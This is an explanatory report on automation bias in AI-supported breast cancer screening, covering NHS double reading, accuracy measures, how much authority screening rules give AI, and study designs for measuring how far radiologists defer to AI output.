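# Automation bias in image screening when AI advises and when it decides

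## Screening reads, AI aids and automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to make errors by following a machine's output instead of examining the evidence oneself. Psychologists named it in the 1990s while studying pilots and cockpit aids. It has since become a practical concern in medical screening, above all in mammography, the X-ray imaging of the breast. Screening programmes examine very large numbers of women who feel well, few of whom have cancer, and artificial intelligence (AI) can now examine the same images as radiologists. Whether the AI helps depends partly on its accuracy and partly on how people respond to its output.

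### One mammogram's path

In England, the National Health Service (NHS) invites women for breast screening every three years from the age of 50 until their 71st birthday. Under the *Breast screening pathway requirements*, a mammographer takes two images of each breast, and readers examine them afterwards. Each reader does a screening read, which means examining images from a person without symptoms and choosing either "recall for further tests" or "no recall".

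The national guidance on image reading, *Breast screening*, requires two people to read every case but lets each service choose whether the second reader works blind, without knowing the first reader's opinion. Even when the second reading is meant to be blind, paperwork sometimes reveals that opinion. The guidance cites evidence that blind reading increases both the share of cancers found and the number of false alarms. If so, some second readers were probably relying on a colleague's opinion well before any software offered them one.

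When the two reads disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where a third reader or a small panel makes the final decision. Some English services also arbitrate cases that both readers want to recall, to lower a high recall rate. Arbitration can remove false alarms, but it cannot recover a cancer that both readers missed, because such cases don't go to arbitration. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a similar arrangement in Germany, with two independent radiologists and, where necessary, a consensus conference or arbitration.

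A recalled woman goes to an assessment clinic, where staff examine her, take further images, usually including ultrasound, and take a needle biopsy if the findings call for one. The *Clinical guidance for breast cancer screening assessment* acknowledges that recall causes significant anxiety and that most recalled women do not have cancer. A woman whose cancer both readers missed receives a normal result. If her cancer is then found before her next invitation, radiologists call it an interval cancer.

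An AI aid can enter this path at several points. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) describes the system in the Swedish MASAI trial, which gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious regions. Depending on the programme's rules, such output may only advise the readers, count as one of the two reads, or decide the result outright for some women.

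### Counting right and wrong reads

Cancer is rare among screened women. In MASAI, which randomised about 106,000 women, AI-supported reading detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and standard double reading detected 5.0, according to Sánchez (2026) in *Augmentation or erosion?*. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that a Korean study, AI-STREAM, found 5.70 per 1,000 with AI support and 5.01 without. Six per 1,000 is therefore a fair round figure for the programmes behind much of the research. The English rate was higher in 2024/25, at 9.0 per 1,000, according to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026), and is the better figure for decisions about an English service. These are all detection rates, and the true prevalence, the share of images that contain a target, is somewhat higher because screening misses some cancers.

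At these rates, an individual reader sees long runs of normal images. NHS readers must report at least 4,000 screening cases a year, which would include about 24 cancers at six per 1,000. If an AI aid caught three quarters of those, the reader would see about six cancers a year that the aid had missed, and might not learn of some of them until much later.

The usual measures of accuracy all come from one table of counts. The figures below, from *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* (Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues, 2023), show the outcome of ordinary double reading with arbitration, without AI. The mammograms came from one Danish region and date from August 2014 to August 2018. "Cancer" means a cancer that doctors confirmed at screening or before the next round, within 24 months.

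| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Recalled | 1,509 | 5,352 | 6,861 |
| Not recalled | 532 | 250,278 | 250,810 |
| Total | 2,041 | 255,630 | 257,671 |

Sensitivity, the share of cancers that the readers recalled, was 73.9% (1,509 of 2,041). Specificity, the share of cancer-free examinations that they did not recall, was 97.9% (250,278 of 255,630). The recall rate, the share of all examinations that they recalled, was 2.7%. Positive predictive value, the share of recalls that turned out to be cancer, was 22.0% (1,509 of 6,861).

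Some of the 532 cancers in the lower row will have been invisible on the images or will have grown afterwards. The counts do not show how many of the 532 a more careful reader would have seen.

Positive predictive value needs particular care because it changes with prevalence. At the Danish sensitivity and specificity, it would be about 18% in a population with six cancers per 1,000 and about 24% in one with nine per 1,000, even though reading accuracy was the same. A service could also raise the figure by recalling only the most obvious cancers. The NHS *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice* therefore has services examine it together with recall and detection rates.

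### Skill and suspicion

Two equally skilled readers can have quite different recall rates. One of them may simply require less suspicion before acting. That requirement is the reader's decision criterion, and a reader who lowers it will catch more cancers and recall more healthy women. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics and psychology, separates the criterion from the ability to tell targets from non-targets. The measure of ability is d-prime:

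d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate is one minus the specificity. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 2.3% becomes about −2. A d′ of zero means the reader does no better than guessing. The formula assumes that the reader's suspicion follows two normal curves of equal width, one for images with cancer and one for images without. Real reads fit this assumption only roughly.

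The Danish data supply an example. The first readers, taken alone, had a hit rate of 63.7% and a false-alarm rate of 2.2%, so their d′ was 0.35 − (−2.01), or 2.36. Elhakim and colleagues also ran a commercial AI system, Transpara 1.7.0, on the same mammograms and tried two cut-offs on its 10-point score. With a cut-off of 9.57 the AI matched the first readers' hit rate but had a false-alarm rate of 3.5%, which gives a d′ of 2.16. With a cut-off of 9.71 its hit rate fell to 58.6% and its false-alarm rate to 2.2%, for a d′ of 2.23. The higher cut-off lost 104 cancers and spared more than 3,000 healthy women a recall, yet d′ hardly moved, because a change of cut-off changes the criterion and leaves the system's ability as it was. (The software dates from 2023 or earlier, so its scores are history and no guide to current products.)

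If detection and recall both rise after a service installs an AI aid, readers may simply have become more willing to recall, without getting better at telling cancer from its absence. Danish first readers, for example, would be expected to catch about 71% of cancers without any aid if they tolerated a false-alarm rate of 3.5%. The MASAI trial found a real gain in discrimination. Sánchez reports a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, with a specificity of 98.5% in both arms. These figures give the whole reading procedure a d′ of about 3.0 with AI and 2.8 without it.

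### Automation bias and its two errors

A good average result can hide errors that the aid causes. Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, studied such errors among users of automated flight aids. *Automation bias*, which they wrote with colleagues, describes the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and ...", meaning a mental shortcut people use instead of checking the information carefully.

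Later definitions vary. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement from five radiology societies, Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024) describe a tendency to favour the decisions of AI systems over human ones, and warn that fatigue or a shortage of radiologists may make it worse. This second definition is rather broad for judging a screening programme, because it includes siding with a more accurate AI on a difficult image, which may benefit the patient. The narrower sense, in which the output replaces the reader's own examination and an error follows, is more useful here.

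The errors come in two forms. Skitka described both for automated aids in general in *Automation*, a final report to NASA Ames. In screening, an omission error is missing a target because the AI did not flag it. Conti and colleagues give the example of a radiologist in a busy session who sees no AI marks, signs the examination off as negative, and misses a small mass. A commission error is wrongly reporting a target because the AI flagged it. For example, a reader might recall a woman because the AI marked a patch of overlapping tissue that the reader would otherwise have dismissed.

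Double reading protects better against commission errors than against omission errors. If one reader makes a commission error, the other may disagree and arbitration may correct it. If not, the assessment clinic usually will, but only after anxiety and perhaps a biopsy. An omission error may go uncorrected when both readers have seen the same unmarked image from the same AI, because they may both pass it for the same reason, and the case then never reaches an arbitrator or the clinic.

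Not every miss on an unflagged image is an omission error in this sense, because readers also miss cancers without AI. The Danish first readers missed 36% of cancers that way. To show that an aid causes misses, an experimenter has to know what people would have done without it. In one study, Skitka compared students with and without an automated monitor on a simulated flight task. Those with the monitor missed an average of 2.4 out of six events that it failed to announce, while those without it missed 0.2.

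### Agreement, deference and false alarms

Researchers also describe how people respond to an aid, whether or not an error follows. Compliance is the share of AI-flagged images on which the reader also reports a target. Reliance is the share of unflagged images on which the reader also reports no target. Both measure agreement, which is easily mistaken for influence. The Danish first readers never saw the AI's scores and recalled only 2.7% of mammograms. Even if the AI had left every recalled mammogram unflagged at its higher cut-off, their reliance would have been 97%. The relevant measure for automation bias is deference, which is how much the AI's output changes a reader's decision from what it would have been without that output.

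Because cancer is rare, readers can come to trust the AI too little when it flags an image and too much when it doesn't. At the higher Danish cut-off, only 17.4% of the AI's flags fell on women with cancer, nearly five false flags for each true one. A reader who sees many false flags may start to dismiss the true ones as well, which is the cry-wolf effect. Among the images the AI did not flag, only about one in 300 belonged to a woman with cancer, so a reader could skim those for weeks and seldom learn of a mistake. The same reader may therefore dismiss a correct flag and also trust the AI when it wrongly leaves an image unmarked. A single rating of how much that reader "trusts the AI" would not show either habit.

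### Complacency, anchoring and algorithm aversion

Automation bias overlaps with several other ideas, and the differences affect what a service can do about each. Complacency is too little monitoring, as when a reader glances at unflagged images instead of searching them properly. It describes attention rather than the decision, so a reader can be complacent all day without it causing an error if no unflagged image contains a cancer. The radiologist in the busy session shows both complacency and automation bias. But people can also look properly and still go wrong. Skitka's later experiments tested whether participants failed to seek out contrary evidence, or noticed it and discounted it in favour of the machine. Making readers spend longer on each image might help with a failure to look, but it would do little for a reader who has seen the mass and lets a low AI score outweigh it.

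Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first information seen, whatever its source. An old report of a harmless cyst can anchor a radiologist as firmly as software can. In an example from Conti and colleagues, an AI tool gives a lesion a low malignancy score, and the radiologist drops an earlier worry about the fine lines radiating from it. A biopsy later shows invasive cancer. Withholding the AI's output until the reader has formed an opinion should weaken anchoring, because anchoring depends on what comes first. MASAI readers viewed each examination first without the AI's marks and then with them. Readers can still defer to the AI at the second look, so this order does not eliminate automation bias.

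Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is the rejection of good machine advice, even from an aid that outperforms the reader. The cry-wolf effect can produce the same behaviour, but it develops after many false alarms, whereas an averse reader may distrust the aid from the first day. Fewer false flags should therefore reduce the cry-wolf effect but may not reduce algorithm aversion.

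How much a reader's power to overrule the AI protects patients depends on these tendencies. Under an advisory AI, a human makes the decision on every image, which protects patients to the extent that readers catch the AI's mistakes without rejecting its correct findings. Under an authoritative AI, the output determines what happens to some or all images, and no human can reverse it at that step. Readers therefore cannot defer to the AI there, but they also cannot catch its mistakes. Does a reader who may overrule the AI protect patients better than a rule that lets the AI's output stand, and for which images and readers?

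## Writing down what the AI may decide

How well a rule protects against errors depends on its exact terms, because "advisory" and "authoritative" are two ends of a range. Some rules let the AI add a recall but never cancel one, while others let it clear a woman but not recall anyone. A service has to ask separately who can still catch a cancer that the AI did not flag and who can still dismiss a flag on a healthy woman.

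### From marks on the screen to no human read

When AI only advises, the reader sees its marks or score while examining the images. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviewed 13 studies, two of which used AI only in this way. In those two, radiologists could consult heat maps and scores, but no cut-off score triggered any action. The reader can correct both the AI's false positives and its false negatives. A second reader can too, but in one of the two studies, from Córdoba in Spain, both readers saw the AI's output, so one wrong output could mislead both.

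A service can also withhold the output until the reader has recorded an opinion. The same person still corrects the AI's errors, but can now compare the output with an earlier judgement. The rule needs to state how the reader may change that first opinion. If the reader can change it in either direction, one who spotted a cancer might drop the recall after seeing that the AI did not flag it. If the reader can only add recalls after seeing the output, the AI cannot cause that error, but more healthy women will probably be recalled.

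An AI used as an independent reader replaces one of two radiologists and has a vote on recall, with a human arbitrator settling disagreements. When the AI misses a cancer, the remaining radiologist can still vote to recall the woman, and the arbitrator can uphold that vote. When the AI flags a healthy woman, the arbitrator can dismiss the flag. But if the AI and the radiologist both choose "no recall", as they will for most women, the case closes after a single human read. If both choose recall, an arbitrator sees the case only in services that also arbitrate agreed recalls. Two of the studies that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed also tried a rule with no arbitrator, in which either vote was enough for recall. Under that rule, nobody can dismiss a false flag before the woman reaches the assessment clinic.

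The name given to an AI can obscure how much it decides. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* (2026) calls an AI that replaces one of two radiologists an "AI-companion" and says that decision-making authority stays with the radiologist. This is true when the two disagree. But when the AI agrees with the radiologist that a woman needs no recall, its agreement closes a case that a second radiologist would otherwise have examined.

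When the AI triages examinations to one read or two, it decides how many radiologists look at each examination, but not whether to recall the patient. In MASAI, examinations with scores from 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those with a score of 10 went to two. If the AI gives a cancer a low score, the radiologist can still catch it, but there is no second reader to catch a miss, and the radiologist may know that the score was low. If the AI wrongly gives a high score, the examination gets an extra read, and either reader can argue against recall.

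Other rules require further examination of every flagged image, through either another review by the readers or a recall. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that in the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, examinations above a set score went to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged them. Humans could still dismiss the AI's flags. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports that readers dismissed most of them in GEMINI, an evaluation in one Scottish NHS service. Readers saw the AI's opinion only after ordinary double reading had ended without a recall. They reviewed 1,345 flagged cases, recalled 55 of the women and found 11 more cancers. They dismissed over half of the remaining cases because they saw no notable change from earlier mammograms.

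In the "decision-referral" designs that Sossavi and colleagues describe, a score above the upper cut-off triggers a recall that no reader can revoke, so the first people able to correct a false flag are the staff of the assessment clinic. These designs also clear the lowest-scoring examinations automatically, so no reader can catch a cancer among them. MASAI's recall rule was less strict. Readers were to recall women in the top 1% of AI risk unless they saw an obvious false positive, which puts the burden of proof on the reader who disagrees. At least one radiologist read every examination below that band.

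A rule can also remove unflagged images from human view without forcing any recall. Readers can still dismiss false flags, but no one at the screening stage can catch a cancer that the AI missed. The error is found only if the woman develops symptoms, attends a later screen, or is in a sample that the service re-reads as a check. In the studies that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed, such rules removed between 20% and 70% of examinations. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that a Spanish trial has since tried this approach in practice, leaving about two-thirds of examinations unread by radiologists.

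Descriptions of such schemes can mislead a hurried reader. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, discuss a Norwegian proposal to send only high-risk scans for "a second read by a radiologist". The AI does the first read, so apparently no human would read the low-risk scans.

In the most autonomous arrangement, the AI decides every case. Nobody in the programme can then correct a miss, although the clinic can still correct a false recall. Four of the reviewed studies calculated results for AI alone, but Sossavi and colleagues regard this as a technical benchmark with no direct counterpart in current breast screening. *Challenges in translational machine learning* (2022) gives an example from elsewhere in medicine: IDx-DR, a US-approved system that detects diabetic eye disease autonomously.

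### Levels of automation and what they leave out

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides a vocabulary for such differences. It divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. The paper's scale for decisions has ten levels. At level 1 the person works unaided, at level 4 the computer suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries out that option once the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto before the computer acts, and at level 10 the computer acts without consulting or informing anyone.

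Dividing automation into stages is useful in screening. Marking a mammogram automates analysis, recommending "recall" automates part of the decision, and sending out the normal-result letter automates the action as well. The scale works less well for a whole product, because the same rule can give the AI different powers over different images. If a service hides unflagged images, the AI is near the top of the scale for those images and near the middle for the flagged ones.

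The same software can also be given different levels of authority. Five of the 13 studies in the review used Transpara 1.7.0. In Córdoba it displayed marks and scores, in MASAI it allocated readers, and in the Danish data from the previous section it replaced the second reader. In a simulation on mammograms from Denmark's Capital Region, a rule cleared examinations with scores below 5, recalled those above 9.989, and left only the rest for human readers. De Vries and colleagues modelled 17 workflows for one AI in one service. A procurement document that gives only the product's name and accuracy therefore leaves out most of what determines the AI's authority.

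The written rule can also differ from what happens in the reading room. Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, find this problem in European medical-device law, which distinguishes software that informs a clinical decision from software that drives one. The distinction rests on the manufacturer's declared purpose, even though the software's influence depends on how clinicians behave. On a "formalist" reading, the declaration settles the question, which gives manufacturers certainty but also lets them avoid regulation by calling a product merely advisory. On a "functional" reading, the software's actual capacity to sway decisions counts too.

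Khan and Saeed prefer the functional reading, provided that the software works on an individual patient's data and that its influence is reasonably foreseeable. Their position seems right for a screening service too, whatever the courts decide, because a missed cancer does the same harm whether the reader could not overrule the AI or could but never did. It does make the service's job harder, because the service can look up who has formal authority in the protocol but has to measure who has it in practice.

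### The arithmetic of each rule

A simple calculation shows how much the rule affects sensitivity. Among women with cancer, let *a* be the share whose images the AI flags, *c* the share of flagged women whom the reader recalls, and *m* the share of unflagged women whom the reader recalls. When the AI only advises, sensitivity is a·c + (1 − a)·m. Forcing recall on every flag sets c to 1, hiding unflagged images from the reader sets m to 0, and letting the AI decide alone does both.

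The same reasoning gives the false-alarm rate among women without cancer. Here a₀ is the share of these women whom the AI flags, c₀ the share of flagged women whom the reader recalls, and m₀ the share of unflagged women whom the reader recalls. The results below use invented values for a single reader: a = 0.85, c = 0.95 and m = 0.25 for women with cancer, and a₀ = 0.05, c₀ = 0.30 and m₀ = 0.015 for women without.

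| Rule | Sensitivity | Result | False-alarm rate | Result |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| AI advises | a·c + (1 − a)·m | 0.845 | a₀·c₀ + (1 − a₀)·m₀ | 0.029 |
| Every flag forces recall | a + (1 − a)·m | 0.888 | a₀ + (1 − a₀)·m₀ | 0.064 |
| Unflagged images hidden | a·c | 0.808 | a₀·c₀ | 0.015 |
| AI alone | a | 0.850 | a₀ | 0.050 |

On these figures, a reader with full power to overrule the AI finds slightly fewer cancers than the AI would find alone. The reader catches cancers the AI missed, equal to 3.75% of all cancers, but loses another 4.25% by dismissing correct flags. Advice gives higher sensitivity only when (1 − a)·m is greater than a·(1 − c), which here requires m above about 0.28. The reader does, however, lower the false-alarm rate from 5.0% to 2.9%.

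Suppose that the low m is partly automation bias, and that readers who did not defer to the AI would recall half of the cancers in unflagged images. With m at 0.50, advice would have a sensitivity of 0.883, almost as high as forced recall achieved at the lower m. In 10,000 women with 60 cancers, deference would therefore make readers miss a little over two more cancers. Forced recall stops readers from dismissing true flags, but they still judge the unflagged images, so the same deference would make them miss the same number of cancers.

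On these values, forced recall finds about 2.5 more cancers per 10,000 women than advice at the same m, but it also recalls about 350 more women who do not have cancer. Hiding unflagged images halves the false alarms but misses every cancer the reader would have found in those images. This loss shrinks as readers defer more to the AI. If m fell to zero, advice would find exactly the same cancers as hiding the images, and the service would be paying people to look at thousands of mammograms without any gain in detection.

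The table has no row for an independent reader because arbitration adds more quantities. If either vote is enough to recall a woman, the formula is the same as for forced recall, except that m now describes a reader who has not seen the AI's output. An arbitrator then lowers both the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate by rejecting false flags along with some true ones.

Using a reader's ordinary sensitivity as the value of m would be a mistake. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) modelled a similar pairing of a person and a computer aid for X-ray films, and concentrated on whether the two tend to fail on the same cases. If a faint cancer is hard for both, m will be low even for a reader who ignores the AI completely, so a low m does not prove automation bias.

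### When the rule changes the reader

The formulas treat c and m as fixed, but a new rule may change them. Parasuraman and colleagues warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", and hiding images is an example. With the invented values above, a reader who sees only flagged images would find cancer in about one in eleven of them instead of six in a thousand, and might well become more willing to recall. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, had the same problem with baggage images, and left the setting that hid "safe" bags out of the accuracy comparison because it changed the decisions the operator could make.

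Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, found large shifts of this kind. They had three radiologists double-read 758 old screening mammograms, half from women with cancer, with consensus discussion. The original screening reads of those images had a sensitivity of 61% and a specificity of 98%. Reading the enriched list without AI, the study radiologists had a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 67%. Six weeks later they read the list again with an AI whose cut-off suited ordinary screening, and sensitivity fell to 75% while specificity rose to 86%. With the AI, they missed 39 cancers that they had found unaided and found 16 that they had previously missed.

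The study has weaknesses as evidence about a live service. The original readers were different people with access to biopsy histories, a false recall in a laboratory harms no one, and the session with AI always came second. Even so, the changes were large enough to make it unsafe to measure c and m under one rule and apply them under another. De Vries and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in GEMINI, where the simulated workflows assume that readers would behave as before.

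### Where the risk goes

When the AI decides, the reader's bias can't affect the result for that image, but much of the risk of error shifts to the threshold. When the AI only advises, a badly set threshold gives readers worse information, which they may notice and correct. If the same threshold determines who gets a human read, a small shift can clear many women before anyone notices.

Thresholds need attention because AI scores can shift. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that when 12 NHS sites ran Google's mammography AI on live cases without letting it affect care, the scores had shifted enough to require a new threshold. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (2026) identifies the make of X-ray machine as a source of variation, and *Performance across different versions of an artificial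 intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) identifies regular software updates as another. In GEMINI, the AI flagged 14.6% of examinations, compared with 13.0% in an earlier study at the same site. The vendor had recommended recalibration beforehand, but time and governance constraints prevented it.

Some of the risk passes to people later in the screening process. Arbitrators have to resolve the disagreements that an independent AI creates, and Sossavi and colleagues caution that replacing a second reader may simply shift the work to arbitration. Clinic staff have to handle the forced recalls. A family doctor who sees a woman with a lump and a recent normal result needs to know whether any person looked at her mammogram.

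Whoever writes the rule has to state, for each possible output, who sees it and when, what follows automatically, and who can reverse it. The rule also has to name who may change the threshold and cover images that get no output. In GEMINI, the AI could not read 1,260 examinations because they fell outside its intended use, and a computer fault kept the images of another 4,992 women from reaching it.

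## Measuring how far readers defer

Researchers cannot observe deference directly, because each read happens either with the AI's output or without it. In a reader study, where specialists examine images with known diagnoses, researchers have to estimate what a reader who saw the AI's output would have decided without it.

### Agreement with a wrong AI

The most common mistake is to count readers as deferring whenever they agree with a wrong AI. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to show how far off such a count can be. Eight hospital pathologists each diagnosed 658 lung cases from digital slides twice, four weeks apart, with the AI's suggested diagnosis on screen in only one of the two sessions. Their accuracy was 83.2% without the AI and 91.7% with it. The AI's suggestion was wrong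 in 120 of the 5,264 assisted reads, and the pathologist's diagnosis matched it in 93 of those 120 (77.5%).

In 81 of those 93 reads, however, the same pathologist had also been wrong without the AI, and in the other 12 had been right. On frozen sections, which pathologists examine during surgery, they matched a wrong suggestion in 12 of 16 reads, and had also been wrong without the AI in all 12.

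A better estimate counts only the reads that the pathologists got right without the AI. Of the 120 reads with a wrong AI suggestion, there were 34 of these, and the pathologists changed to the wrong suggestion in 12 of them, or 35%. The paper reports harm of 0.2%, which is the same 12 divided by all 5,264 reads, so that figure depends mostly on how seldom the AI was wrong. Across the 120 reads, the pathologists made 86 errors without the AI and 94 with it, a net increase of eight.

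The figure of 12 could be too low or too high. In 45 of the 81 reads, the task was to name the organ in which a tumour had started, and there are several ways to get that wrong. In some of these reads, the pathologist may have switched from one wrong organ to the AI's wrong organ, which would also be deference. The figure could be too high because people who read a case twice don't always agree with themselves. In 20 reads the pathologists went from right to wrong even though the AI was right, so a few of the 12 might have changed anyway.

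The 120 reads are also a smaller sample than they appear, because all eight pathologists saw the same 15 AI mistakes, seven of them in the organ task. Six of the pathologists co-wrote the paper and may have trusted the AI more than outsiders would.

### When the reader and the AI disagree

If a reader records an opinion before seeing the AI's output, each disagreement between the two can end in one of four ways. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) describes these four outcomes, using a scheme from earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues. "Reliance" here means following any advice from the AI, which is broader than the earlier definition based on the share of unflagged images. The counts below are invented and assume that readers never change an opinion that matches the AI's output.

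| First opinion | AI | Final decision | Outcome | Reads |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance | 7 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | 3 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance | 12 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance | 8 |
| Right | Right | Right | No disagreement | 62 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | No disagreement | 8 |
| | | | Total | 100 |

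In ten reads, the reader's first opinion was right and the AI's advice was wrong. The reader kept the right answer in seven of them, so relative self-reliance is 70% and the over-reliance rate is 30%. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first opinions that the reader corrected after right advice, here 12 of 20, or 60%. An ideal reader would score 100% on both relative self-reliance and relative AI reliance. Counting every agreement with wrong advice would have given 11 of 18, or 61%, about double the over-reliance rate.

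The same calculation works for the lung trial if the unaided session is treated as the first opinion. In 797 reads, the pathologists were wrong on their own but had a correct suggestion available. They reached the right diagnosis in 473 of these reads (59%) and stayed wrong in the other 324. Failing to use good advice therefore left far more errors in place than following bad advice created. Researchers could easily miss this in a study designed only to look for automation bias.

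"Over-reliance" does not always have this meaning. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had 51 Hungarian high-school students judge 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, with and without a deliberately imperfect AI. They report over-reliance in 15.6% of the 2,550 assisted reads, or about 400, but this includes every read in which the student's final answer matched a wrong answer from the AI. The students also recorded their first opinions, and they changed from a right answer to a wrong one only 59 times.

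A reader can also follow the AI about as often as is sensible, but on the wrong images. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely from the loss from misjudging when to follow it. The reader in the table followed the AI in 15 of the 30 disagreements and was right in 19. Someone deciding by coin toss would follow it about as often and be right in about 15. The reader can therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent, but following the AI every time would have given 20 right answers, one more than the reader got.

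That comparison treats all errors as equally serious, which they are not in screening. The three over-reliant reads in the table could all be omission errors, each a missed cancer, or all commission errors, each an unnecessary recall. A screening study should report the two rates separately.

### What each design can identify

The table requires a first opinion, but in many services the AI's marks are on the screen from the start. A better method for those services is to have readers assess the same cases with and without AI, with a gap (a washout) between sessions. This captures the AI's influence on where readers look as well as on what they conclude. Researchers can calculate the average effect, including separately for images where the AI was wrong. They cannot show that the AI caused the change in any particular read, because the reader might have changed their answer anyway.

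Testing readers in two sessions introduces order effects, since readers may remember cases, become quicker, or get bored. Researchers can balance these effects by randomly assigning half the readers to start with the AI, as Guo, Zhang and colleagues did. They also compared the two halves in the first session alone, before anyone had seen a case twice. The odds of a correct diagnosis were 2.48 times as high with AI in that session and 2.31 times as high in the full trial, so memory of the cases probably didn't inflate the result. *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (2026) reports a crossover study in which the order affected reading time and, on biopsies, confidence, but had no significant effect on accuracy.

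The order of sessions can also affect accuracy. On one of the two sets of answers that Baltay and colleagues used, the students' odds of being right were about 24% lower in the second session. If all the students had used the AI second, it would have looked less helpful than it was. The mammography study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues may have the same problem, because its AI session always came second.

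When readers give an opinion before and after seeing the AI's output, each change of mind can be linked to a particular piece of advice. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), clinicians assessed disease of the voice box, then saw a card with the AI's assessment and decided again. Of 800 paired assessments, 99 went from wrong to right and 43 from right to wrong. Accuracy rose from 49.8% to 56.8%, but that rise alone would not have revealed the 43 new errors. Some clinicians may have changed their minds only because they had a second look. A comparison group that looked again without any AI output would show how many.

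Asking for a first opinion can also change how readers behave. Someone who has committed to an answer may defend it, and will then appear less deferential than a reader who sees the AI's marks from the start. Readers also have to search the whole image before the AI can influence them, so the design can hardly detect whether the AI would have led them to skip part of it. Readers who know that advice is coming might put less effort into the first opinion. Baltay and colleagues checked for this last problem and found none, as the students' first opinions in the AI session were as accurate as their answers in the session without AI (60.4% in both). Their check cannot show whether committing to an answer changed how the students treated the advice. To test that, researchers would have to randomise when readers see the AI's advice.

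This limitation affects much of the published work. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. In 20 of them, participants gave an opinion before seeing the AI's advice, and 20 used novices. The reliance rates in these studies are therefore weak evidence about radiologists who see the AI's marks while they search an image.

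All of these designs need enough AI errors to study, but a reader in ordinary screening might see only about six cancers a year that the AI missed. Researchers therefore often plant errors. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a 2023 mammography experiment in which 12 of 40 cases carried a deliberately wrong suggestion.

By planting errors, researchers can measure how often readers follow a mistake, but not how often the AI would make one in routine use. Readers may also trust an AI that is wrong on 30% of cases less than they would trust a more accurate one. If researchers falsify the output for an easy image, they test a mistake that a real AI would rarely make and that readers can easily dismiss. In a study covered by AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive*, researchers shifted 30%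 of the AI's recommendations on 200 mammograms by one category of suspicion to keep the errors plausible.

A study can also use the AI's real mistakes and include more of them than readers would normally see, as Baltay and colleagues did. These images tend to be hard for people too, so the study also has to measure how well readers do on them without AI. The eye-tracking study in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* took this measurement.

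Random assignment can isolate the effect of the advice's source. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* cites an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice but some of it was labelled as coming from AI. Wrong advice made doctors less accurate whichever label it had. Because the experiment holds the advice constant, it does not capture how a real AI's advice would differ from a colleague's. Researchers can instead randomise patients between whole reading procedures, as in MASAI. This measures the effect on detection and recall, which is what a screening service most needs to know, but does not show how much of that effect came from deference.

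### Replacing a first reader

The same distinction applies when an AI replaces the first of two readers and the second reader can see its opinion. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, estimated two effects of this change. The total effect is the change in final accuracy, from any cause, when an AI replaces a human first reader. The controlled direct effect compares second readers' performance after an AI opinion with their performance after a human opinion when both opinions are right or both are wrong.

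With the AI as first reader, the odds of a correct final decision were 0.75 times those with a human first reader, largely because the AI raised more false alarms. This is the total effect, which a service needs when deciding whether to replace its first readers. When the analysis held the correctness of the first opinion constant, the odds were 2.14 times as high with the AI. This controlled direct effect is more useful for designing the second reader's task.

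Radiologists may examine an AI's opinion more sceptically than a colleague's, but even readers who treat both alike will correct more of the AI's mistakes if those mistakes are easier to recognise. In this study, second readers corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms on large benign calcifications but only 21% of those on benign masses.

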